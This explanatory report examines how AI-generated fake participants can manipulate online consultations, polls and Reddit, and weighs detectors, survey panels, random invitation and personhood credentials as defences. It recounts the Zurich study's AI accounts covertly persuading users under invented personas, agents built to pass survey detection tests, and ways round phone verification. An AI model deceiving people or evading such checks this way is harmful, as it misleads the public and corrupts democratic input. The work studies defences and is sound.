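Members of r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to write replies and counted the deltas. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

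The team described its method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Language models wrote 16 candidate replies to a post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content. The software waited before posting, usually about 15 minutes, so that the reply didn't arrive implausibly fast. For some posts, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier activity.

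These personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, and replies written without the personal details 17%. Replies from a model trained on the forum's successful comments earned one 9% of the time, and those from human commenters about 3%. The comparison may be biased, because the team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted, and deletion may not have been random. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program*, also object that the study did not control for other bots, so some of the users it persuaded may have been language models.

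The team observed that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments", which matters more for detection. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI, so anyone who suspected it had grounds to complain.

Reddit was better at detecting the accounts than its users were. It removed 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers later disclosed, according to Alpert and Adams, and a spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified most of them before the disclosure. Yet Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known about the experiment. Apparently its systems flagged individual accounts, but nobody realised they were connected.

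Catching 21 of 34 accounts makes manipulation more expensive but doesn't prevent it. An operator who needs 19 surviving accounts, as in the 100-voter example, would have to start with about 50 if the platform caught the same share. Schroeder and colleagues think technical defences should be judged by whether they raise an attacker's costs, since none can be foolproof. However, banning a fake account doesn't undo its influence on real people. If it has already persuaded someone, that person's later votes are genuine, and detection gives no grounds for removing them.

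### How the experiment came to light

The public learned of the experiment because the researchers told the forum's moderators about it after collecting their data, and the moderators informed members in late April 2025. The AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

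The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the lead researcher received a formal warning, but the university at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

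There are less harmful ways to study the question. OpenAI had measured its models' persuasiveness with material from the same forum by recruiting testers to judge the replies. That design doesn't test whether unsuspecting users notice an AI, but a platform could test detection by warning participants that some accounts will be fake and asking for their consent. The warning would make people more suspicious than usual, so it would be more worrying if they still missed the fakes.

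### Long texts and short ones

Software has become very good at recognising AI writing when it has enough text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models and specialised detectors on 36,427 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the entirely AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by humans. Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the paper's authors, also detected 97% and flagged none of the human texts.

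The general-purpose models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram classified as human-written. Some of these flags may be correct, because nobody can be sure who wrote the articles.

The models can also judge separately who wrote a text and who had the ideas. This is useful for a convener, who may not mind if a resident asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint. In a smaller sample, when an AI had written or polished a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a human 99% of the time. But an operator could exploit the distinction by supplying the arguments and leaving only the wording to the AI.

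The same ability threatens honest participants' anonymity. Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users without being given a list of candidates. A convener who uses such a model to look for fakes among anonymous comments could also find out who wrote some of the real ones.

But the documents in this test averaged 751 words, and a statement on a consensus-finding platform may have only ten. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) measured how well detectors work as texts get shorter, counting length in tokens (words or pieces of words). They set each detector to flag 5% of human texts at every length, then measured the share of AI texts it caught. Binoculars, the best of the three detectors they tested, caught 59% of AI texts at 200 tokens, 22% at 50 and 10.5% at ten, which is only about twice the rate at which it flagged human texts.

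Results are worse if someone sets a detector's cut-off on long texts and then uses it on short ones. Such a detector averages a score over all the tokens in a text, and short averages vary more than long ones. If the cut-off for 200-token texts is 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, only 1% of human texts exceed it. At 50 tokens the spread is twice as wide, so the same cut-off is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12% of human texts exceed it. Janga and Zhan found a similar effect with real text, where a Binoculars cut-off meant to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens flagged 29% at ten tokens. Their other two detectors flagged few human texts at short lengths but missed almost all the AI text.

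Janga and Zhan used older open detectors and text from fairly small language models. The systems Desai and colleagues tested would probably do better on short texts. But even an excellent detector would find almost no evidence of authorship in a sentence like "Buses should run every ten minutes", because either a person or a language model could easily write it.

### Fifty real people among 140 removals

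Even a detector that sounds accurate can lead a convener to remove many real people. Suppose 1,000 people and 100 fakes take part in a consultation, and the detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the people. If the convener removes everyone flagged, that is 90 fakes and 50 people. About 36% of those removed are real, because the low false-positive rate applies to a much larger group.

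The table repeats the calculation with the rates from the two studies, as if each participant had written one text.

| Detector | Fakes caught, of 100 | Real people flagged, of 1,000 | Real people among those removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 | 50 | 36% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, long English texts | 97 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Binoculars, 200 tokens | 59 | 50 | 46% |
| Binoculars, 50 tokens | 22 | 50 | 70% |
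| Binoculars, 10 tokens | 10.5 | 50 | 83% |

The proportion of removed accounts that belong to real people also depends on how many fakes there are. With ten fakes instead of a hundred, the detector in the example would remove nine fakes and the same 50 real people, so 85% of those removed would be real. This matters on Community Notes, where fewer than ten fake ratings can be enough.

In the original example, removing the 140 accounts does improve the result, cutting fakes from 9% of all participants to 1%. A convener who only wants a more accurate picture of opinion might accept losing 50 real people, if those 50 were typical of everyone else.

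Detectors often wrongly flag some kinds of human writing more than others. Janga and Zhan found that, for 50-token texts, a cut-off that flagged about 5% of human writing overall flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. Error rates differ even more between languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh, and one freely available tool flagged 81.4% of human-written passages. If people who write in a second language tend to share an opinion group, a detector that mistakes them for machines would shrink that group and make it easier for the remaining fake participants to capture.

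False flags add up when people write more than once. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written statements and its errors are independent, someone who submits ten statements has a 40% chance of at least one false flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) observed this with university applicants, who submit several essays each. Two leading detectors rarely flagged essays written before ChatGPT existed, but the false-flag rate for one of them rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less certain verdicts, as an anxious convener might.

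It would be safer to treat a flag as a reason to check than as proof that a participant is fake. The convener could ask the 140 flagged participants for further evidence that they are real, or publish the result with and without them. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false accusations of being a bot can be used to discredit real people, and a public list of flagged participants would make that easier.

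Votes are a bigger problem for all of these tools. Someone who clicks "agree" 28 times and writes nothing leaves no text to analyse.

### How an AI agent uses a website

A platform can still watch how a participant clicks and types. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded this behaviour while people and seven AI browsing agents booked flights, shopped and took part in a forum. Such agents operate a web browser on a user's behalf. Browser details were of limited use because several agents shared the same ones, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another. The researchers' method detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, detected one.

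Different agents leave different signs that they are not human. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), most agents used the keyboard more than the mouse, while one called Skyvern used a humanlike mix of the two. But Skyvern also filled in forms without pressing any keys, which people cannot do by hand. An agent may therefore pass one test and fail another, until its developers fix the fault.

For a consultation, the evidence is encouraging but incomplete. The convener would need to know how many real people the method wrongly flags, especially among those who use screen readers, voice control or password managers. Voting also involves much less typing than booking a flight, so there is less behaviour to examine. And because the method detects an AI that operates the browser, it could miss a person who clicks the buttons themselves while a language model decides how each of fifty invented participants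 should vote.

### Starting from the result

In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) first check whether results look distorted, and only then identify which accounts appear repeatedly in those that do. They do not try to judge whether any one participant looks human.

Their method compares a batch of recent ratings for a product with that product's usual ratings. The distance between the two is the average number of stars by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If six of thirty ratings rise from three stars to five, for example, the distance from the original batch is 6 × 2 / 30, or 0.4 stars. Small batches differ from the usual pattern by chance, so the method subtracts the distance that chance alone would produce:

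evidence for a batch = measured distance − distance expected by chance

An account's score is the sum of the evidence for all the batches it contributed to. Batches that look normal can have negative evidence, so an honest account that rates many products does not automatically get a high score. The software sets the evidence for each batch before it reads any account names.

Guo and colleagues tested this on historical Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. In a batch of thirty ratings, they changed six to five stars and assigned those six to invented accounts. They then varied how many products each invented account had rated, but kept the altered ratings the same.

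| Products rated by each fake account | Ranking accuracy of the method | Ranking accuracy of simply counting ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 0.797 | 1.000 |

Ranking accuracy (ROC-AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen fake account scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison account. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. As in the base-rate example, the share of fakes among the accounts at the top of the list also depends on how rare fakes are and on the cutoff the investigator chooses, so a value of 0.797 does not mean that 80% of those accounts are fake.

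The method's main limit is that its ranking is no better than chance when each fake account appears only once (first row), although the ratings are just as distorted as in the last row.

In the third column, counting ratings works far better than the method, but this is because of how the test was set up. Few ordinary reviewers had rated more than one of the altered products, so any account that had done so stood out. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison, in which every fake account had a twin that rated the same products at the same times in an unaltered copy of the data. Counting ratings was then useless, at 0.500, while the method reached 0.744 with eight products per account. So an account's repeated appearances in distorted batches carry information beyond how active it is.

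The method helped less in a realistic search. When Guo and colleagues hid the fake accounts among about 1.68 million real ones, an investigator using the method's ranking would have had to inspect 5,144 accounts on average to find half of the fakes. Ranking accounts by activity would have required inspecting only 907, again because few real customers were as active as the fakes. A careful operator could remove that clue by matching the activity of ordinary users.

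Natural changes in opinion also make manipulation hard to detect. Unaltered later Amazon reviews differed from the products' earlier ratings by 0.104 stars more than expected, while the simulated manipulation added only 0.076 stars. Manipulation can even make ratings look more normal. In one test on products with many low ratings among their recent reviews, changing only three ratings to five stars brought the batches closer to their usual pattern. Ranking accuracy fell to 0.182, meaning the method usually ranked the altered batches as less suspicious than the unaltered versions.

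It works better when combined with a search for accounts that repeatedly act together. On a simulated mix of both kinds of manipulation, that search scored 0.750 alone, and the two methods together scored 0.874.

Guo and colleagues state that they do not cover one-off attacks, disposable accounts that cost almost nothing, or accounts that a platform cannot link from one use to the next.

### Would it work on Polis?

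An operator who attacks a single Polis conversation through an open link fits that description well. The accounts are free and disposable, and the operator can easily stop Polis from linking one visit to the next. Few real participants return either, so a fake account that votes once and disappears looks like most real ones.

Even in a single session, a typical participant votes on many statements, so an analyst could treat each statement as a separate product and look for participants who recur wherever the votes seem distorted. It is harder to know what undistorted votes would look like. The Amazon test used 120 earlier ratings for each product, and with only 60 the accuracy against the twins fell from 0.744 to 0.618. A Polis statement has no earlier votes when the conversation opens, and typically ends with only about 79. The analyst could use the early votes as the baseline, but an operator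 who arrived first would then set that baseline.

Votes also shift for honest reasons. If a tenants' association shares the link on the fourth day, its members will arrive together and vote alike. The method would give them high scores. Guo and colleagues caution that a distorted result does not establish coordination or intent. A convener who runs many consultations with the same registered accounts could better distinguish the association from a group of hired fake accounts, because the association would probably appear only in the housing debate, while the fake accounts might appear in every consultation.

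Such a method suits Community Notes better, although Guo and colleagues tested it only on simulated data and Amazon reviews. Established Community Notes accounts are hard to replace, so an operator saves a great deal by using the same ones on many notes. A detector that made reuse risky would remove most of that saving, even if it never caught an operator who attacked only one note.

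## Survey panels and random invitation: does choosing the participants keep AI out?

A convener can decide beforehand who takes part, instead of searching for fake participants afterwards, but gives up that choice by sharing an open link. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that podiatry researchers in Western Australia shared through clinical networks and social media in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had produced most of them.

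A convener who wants more control can buy access to a survey panel, a pool of people whom a company pays to answer questionnaires. People join by answering an advertisement or signing up on a website. AI companies have used such panels to ask the public how models should behave. The alternative is random invitation, which nobody can apply for. The convener picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as home addresses or phone numbers, and contacts them.

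Panels are cheaper and faster than random invitation, and the convener can set quotas, for example half men and half women. But the panel company usually relies on what members say about themselves. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues point out in *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) that someone can falsely claim to be Latino to fill a quota. That is harder with random invitation, because the researcher contacts the participant first.

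### Ten to 52 answers

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood tested how well AI could pass for a panel member by having a program answer surveys as a series of invented Americans. The program took each of 20 standard attention checks, questions that catch people who aren't reading, 300 times. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have done anything impossible, such as visiting the moon. When given tasks that are easy for a machine but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, it declined 97.7% of the time.

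To save time, Westwood generated the program's answers in these trials without having it operate the survey website, so the 99.8% does not measure how well it would evade software that tracks typing and mouse movements.

Another of his results matters more for consensus-finding platforms. When Westwood told the program to favour the Republicans, the share of its invented people who backed the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%. When he told it to favour the Democrats, the share fell to 1%. Yet in both cases, about the same proportion as before said they belonged to each party. The program had produced Democrats who would vote Republican, which is what an operator needs to fabricate agreement between parties. A single instruction is enough to do this if a convener sorts participants by the party they name, but on Polis and Community Notes the accounts would also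 need a matching voting record.

Westwood also took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential race, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated how many fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. Between 10 and 52 would have been enough, at about five cents each.

A small number of fake answers can reverse a poll's result because they only have to outnumber the gap between the candidates. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,599 people is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate reverse it. Reversing a three-point lead takes 49 extra answers, and reversing a ten-point lead takes 161. Pollsters also give extra weight to groups that are underrepresented in their sample, so a fake participant who claims to belong to one can count as more than one person.

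Westwood calculated that an operator would need 55 to 97 fake respondents to push the false result outside the poll's margin of error, 45 more than to just reverse the result. That calculation appears to use the margin for one candidate's share. The margin for the gap between two candidates is about twice as wide, so a false lead outside that margin would take closer to 80 more fake respondents than just reversing the result.

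Nobody added fake answers to these polls. Westwood acknowledges that an operator would first need accounts on the panel, and that the panel would then have to select them. If the panel invited one member in twenty, for example, 52 answers would require about 1,000 accounts. He also thinks polls that recruit from lists of addresses are probably immune.

### The reply from survey researchers

Westwood's paper won PNAS's Cozzarelli Prize, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). But five survey researchers think it overstates the danger. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that it runs together three different problems:

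- People use a language model to help with their answers, mostly to open-ended questions.
- An AI agent completes a survey after a person gives it the link.
- AI agents hold accounts on a managed panel and complete its surveys without human involvement.

Rothschild and colleagues argue that Westwood showed an agent can complete a survey it is given, but not that agents can join a panel, take part repeatedly and stay undetected. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a history for each account, check devices, and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. An agent that passes an attention check still has to get past these checks, and its success doesn't show how many agents are on any given panel. Rothschild and colleagues call for tests inside real panels, at a scale large enough to affect results.

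This is a fair criticism of the word "existential", and it matches the evidence from Community Notes, where rating a note plausibly is much easier than acquiring an established account. But the threat remains, because Westwood's polling example needs only a few dozen successful accounts, and an operator targeting a particular election could prepare them months ahead.

Their complaint that Westwood "withholds its code" is too strong. He published the code that generates and analyses the answers, and held back only the scripts that submit answers to a survey website. But an outsider would need those scripts to test the program against a panel's defences.

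Two of the five people who wrote the reply have declared ties to Prolific. Andrew Gordon works for the company, and David Rothschild used to advise it. Rothschild and three of the others also helped write *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026) for the American pollsters' professional association. PNAS rejected the reply on 22 May 2026, and the five then published it unchanged. Their distinction between the three problems holds regardless of these ties, but their confidence in the panels' defences deserves more caution because Prolific sells access to a panel.

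By then Westwood had moved on from studying what AI could do to looking for it on actual panels. He and Samuel Frederick audited one platform, using typing speed and pasted text as signs of AI, and concluded in PNAS that contamination was "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues object that the article leaves out the questionnaire, the sampling procedure and the analysis, and that routine quality controls would have lowered the reported rate.

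Pasting is also hard to interpret. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some had probably consulted a chatbot, but others may have been moving their own text around.

### How much AI is on the panels

The best independent measurements come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to see how often real people fail them. Some popular tests were useless because more than 16% of the people failed. They kept five tests that fewer than 2% of people failed but commercial AI agents often failed. One looked for inhuman typing, and others hid instructions in transparent text that programs can read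 but people can't see.

They then ran the survey on seven panels.

| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
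| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The last column shows the share of participants who failed, not the share who were AI agents, because a person who looks up an answer or pastes one from a chatbot can fail too. The samples are also small. Prolific's 6% is only 12 people, so its difference from the in-person group could be due to chance. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, clearly did much worse than the rest. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

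The suspect answers also changed a result. Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI to complete surveys as far more ethical than people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test.

Prolific's own research gives lower figures. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific funded and Gordon led, covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% on every other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in a trial, the study's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With so few surveys, the true error rates could still be about 2%. Westwood, who had declined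 an invitation to collaborate on the study, objects that outsiders cannot examine the detector.

The two studies' results probably differ because they counted different things. Prolific's detector looks for automated software, while the tests in the table can also catch people who use a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and found signs of AI help in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, but saw no autonomous agents. When they asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no sign that any did, though such a request will not stop an operator of AI participants.

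A skilled operator might have escaped all these counts, so Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that could complete the survey undetected. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh designer, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that passed all four it attempted. The designer left out the fifth, Google's reCAPTCHA, to avoid breaking terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants were paid $1.

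Zhang and colleagues find that cost reassuring because nobody could make money this way. That is a good argument about fraudsters who want the payment, but an operator who wants to change a result may be willing to lose money. Fifty-two answers at $6.23 each cost $324, which is trivial for a political campaign. Learning the tests in advance is harder, and the researchers sensibly advise changing them often.

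### What panel companies promise

Panel companies say they have ways to keep AI participants out. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) lists safeguards such as a mobile number from a paid American carrier, a comparison with public records, location checks, and limits on how many surveys a member can take. CloudResearch says its Connect panel requires a government identity document and a matching selfie. Prolific offers researchers twice their money back for participants whom its authenticity check flags, but the refund doesn't cover the fake participants that the check misses, which are the concern here.

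These claims come from the sellers, and the table only partly supports them. Verasight and Connect did better than most of the others, but 8.6% of Verasight's respondents and 10.8% of Connect's still failed a test. As with X's phone checks, a real person can also open the account and then let an AI agent answer.

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, found that matching people to public records can even make a sample worse. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three ways of removing people who click through surveys for the reward without answering truthfully. Saying yes to almost everything is one sign of such a respondent. Of 11,114 panel respondents, 7% answered yes to at least ten of 15 questions, which hardly any honest person would do.

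Mercer then kept only those who gave a name and address that matched a commercial database of American voters. This removed 64% of the sample, and the share of yes-sayers rose to 12%. Many honest people had refused to give their details. Only 3% of those who refused were yes-sayers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents supplied details that matched, which may have belonged to somebody else.

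Trap questions worked much better. One asked whether respondents had visited the International Space Station, and 10% said they had. Removing everyone who failed at least one of the four trap questions cut the yes-sayers to 1%. But Westwood's program never failed questions of this kind, so a convener who relied on them would remove only careless humans.

Careless people can distort a consensus-finding platform's results even when nobody is running AI participants. If 7% of participants agree with everything, a statement that 20% of the others support appears to have about 26% support. If those who agree with everything are spread across the opinion groups, they inflate support in every group, which looks like common ground.

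### An invitation nobody can apply for

For its own polls, Pew draws addresses at random from a list of American homes and sends invitations by post. Those who join its panel have one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month and are paid an average of $11 per survey. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, someone with five AI accounts on panels that anyone can join could make $30,000 a month if each account completed 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, while a cheat on Pew's panel would earn $22 a month.

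That explains why people who want money go elsewhere. Someone who wants influence doesn't care about the $22, but random selection is still an obstacle because they cannot create an account without an invitation. A person Pew invites can still ask a chatbot what to answer, but this corrupts only that person's response.

Taiwan used the same principle for an online deliberation in March 2024. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers from the government's official 111 number. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, 1,760 people gave valid responses. Tang, then the digital minister, has said that the organisers chose 447 of them by a second random draw, balanced to match the population by gender, education, place of residence and occupation. The 447 met in small groups on 23 March on an online platform from Stanford University.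 They discussed how AI could help counter false information and deepfakes, according to *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

For a rough calculation, assume that Taiwan has 30 million mobile numbers and that an operator trying to infiltrate this assembly holds 10,000 of them. At the $3 a month that Selvam and colleagues assumed for a phone plan, these would cost $30,000 a month. Invitations were texted to 200,000 numbers, or one in 150, so the operator could expect to receive about 67. If everybody invited had replied, the operator could have expected to win less than one of the 447 seats.

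But fewer than 1% of the people invited gave a valid response, while an operator would answer every invitation. The 67 fakes would have made up 3.7% of the respondents and won about 16 seats. Non-response would have increased the operator's share roughly a hundredfold. The 16 fakes would still have had to get through a live discussion, which is much harder than clicking through a form. They also could not have outvoted the other 431 participants. But in a typed consultation with the same response rate, 16 fakes might be enough to capture a small opinion group.

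### The people who don't answer

Taiwan's response rate was extremely low, but rates have fallen for even the most careful surveys. Druckman and colleagues report that the response rate for the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024. The rate for the American National Election Studies fell from 70% to 33%. Telephone polls average less than 10%. At 33%, a researcher who wants 1,500 participants has to approach about 4,500 people, which is a large part of why random samples are expensive.

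Low response makes a survey less accurate when the people who decline differ from those who accept, as they often do. Trump supporters are less likely than other Americans to accept an invitation to a random-sample survey, and the 2024 election study misjudged the presidential vote by about 5.7 percentage points. Samples of volunteers generally did as well or better. In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that random selection therefore no longer guarantees accuracy. They work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey. Druckman and colleagues accept the problem but still find random samples more accurate for most descriptions of the public, and better protected against AI.

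A measure of agreement across groups is less sensitive to this than a simple count. If half of a distrustful minority stays away, the rest can still form an opinion group, which Polis gives the same weight as any other. But a smaller group is easier to capture. If only fifteen of camp B's thirty members in the 100-voter example had accepted the invitation, ten fakes would have been enough to capture it, instead of nineteen.

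The convener cannot fully correct for this by balancing the sample on gender or education, because people of the same age and education still differ in how much they trust the government. Reserving places by past vote would help, but invitees would have to report their own vote, and an operator could claim whichever vote the panel still needed.

Random invitation also shuts out people who care about the subject but were not drawn. A convener can soften this by letting anyone submit statements through an open link but allowing only the invited sample to vote on them. An operator could still flood the list with statements, so moderators would have to limit it, but extra accounts would bring no extra votes.

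## Proving that each participant is one person

Random invitation limits how many accounts an operator can bring in, but it shuts out everyone whose name does not come up. A consultation that stays open to all needs another way to stop one person from taking part fifty times, usually some kind of identity check. Such a check can answer three different questions:

1. Is this participant a human?
2. Has this human already joined?
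3. Does this human belong to the public that the convener wants to consult?

A puzzle that screens out bots is meant to show that a participant is human, but one person can solve it forty times. In a city's consultation on parking, someone from another country may be human and joining for the first time, yet have no claim to a vote. Duplicates matter most for a consensus-finding platform because one person with forty accounts can form an opinion group as easily as forty people can.

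| Check | Is it a human? | Is it their first time? | Do they belong to the public consulted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone number | Hardly, since software can read the code | Hardly, since numbers are cheap | Suggests a country at most |
| Photo of an identity document | Yes, unless the image is forged or stolen | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the document shows it |
| World ID, based on an eye scan | Yes, at enrolment | Yes, at enrolment | No |
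| Anonymous proof from a passport | Yes, when the state issued the passport | Mostly, though some people have two | Shows nationality but not residence |

None of the three questions requires the convener to know anybody's name, but many checks reveal it anyway.

### A thousand phone numbers

The most common check is a code sent by text message. Vendors sell a way around it. They run "SIM farms", which are banks of thousands of SIM cards, and pass the code to whoever is registering the account. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what they charge on more than 500 platforms. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

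| Country of the number | Price per verification | Price of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |

The nineteen accounts that captured camp B in the 100-voter example would have cost about $5 with American numbers.

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time. If the operator also had to pay for the numbers that failed, 1,000 working accounts would cost about $1,240 from the first vendor and less than $290 from the second. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the type of number. Virtual numbers often carry data identifying them as a business service, and many platforms block them. A physical SIM card looks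 like an ordinary customer's. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

Even $1.24 an account is less than the $3 a month that Selvam and colleagues assumed for Community Notes. But these vendors sell only a single code, so the buyer doesn't keep control of the number. If a platform asked for a new code every few weeks, the operator would have to pay again, and might be locked out of the account if the old number was no longer available.

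Numbers cost more in Japan and Australia because SIM cards are expensive there and buyers have to show photo identification. A convener can use this price difference by accepting only local numbers. Price rises before elections suggest that operators sometimes need local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The researchers found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pose as a resident of another. Requiring local numbers does little in Britain, where they cost ten cents. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, but the averages are too early to show its effect.

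A phone check stops casual duplicates, such as someone who rejoins after clearing the cookie Polis uses to recognise them. But it excludes people who have no phone or share one with their family. It also gives the convener a number that may link participants to their accounts elsewhere.

### Photographs of documents

Many companies instead ask for a photo of a driving licence or passport and a matching selfie. In principle this answers all three questions, but *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a licence, and that criminals can buy photos of real people holding up their passports.

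This check also reveals the most about participants. The convener, or a company it hires, holds a file of names and faces that it may be unable to protect. Torpey (2026) mentions in *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts* that 153 million driving licences went on sale after a breach at an identity verification company. A leak on that scale harms the people in the file and gives other operators documents they can use to pass such checks.

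Requiring genuine documents does not prevent people from reselling accounts either. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a shop that offers TikTok accounts labelled as having passed China's real-name registration. The label is only the seller's claim, but it shows that the seller expects buyers to want verified accounts.

### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is meant to prove that somebody is a real person who has only one such credential, without revealing who they are. Adler and 31 co-authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations set out the idea in August 2024. They drew on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s. The issuer could be a government, a company or a charity. One possible design works like this:

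1. **Enrolment.** The applicant gives the issuer evidence of being a person who has not enrolled before. The evidence can be an identity document, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or the word of people who have already enrolled.
2. **Keys.** The applicant's phone creates two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. The issuer lets each person add one public key to a list. It can record that a tax number has been used without recording which key its owner added.
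3. **Proof.** When the person joins a consultation, the phone proves that it holds the secret key for one of the entries on the list, without revealing which entry. This technique is called a zero-knowledge proof.
4. **Duplicate check.** The phone also computes a code, called a nullifier, from the secret key and the name of the consultation:

code = one-way function (secret key, name of the consultation)

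A person always gets the same code within a consultation, so the convener can reject a second attempt to join. The person gets a different code in another consultation, and nobody can work out the key from either code. The convener learns only that an enrolled person has joined and had not already joined that consultation.

Even if the issuer and the convener compared their records, they could not use the credential to work out who cast which vote. They might still find out from an internet address, a browser's settings or the time of enrolment. Anonymity also depends on the size of the list. If only fifty people hold the credential, each vote can be narrowed down to those fifty.

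This privacy prevents the convener from using one method of finding manipulators. The method, which Guo and colleagues tested on Amazon reviews, looks for accounts that repeatedly appear in distorted results. If each consultation gives people a new code, hired participants look new every time. A convener could use the same name for all its consultations to recognise people who return, but it could then also build up a record of each person's opinions.

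### Several issuers and lost phones

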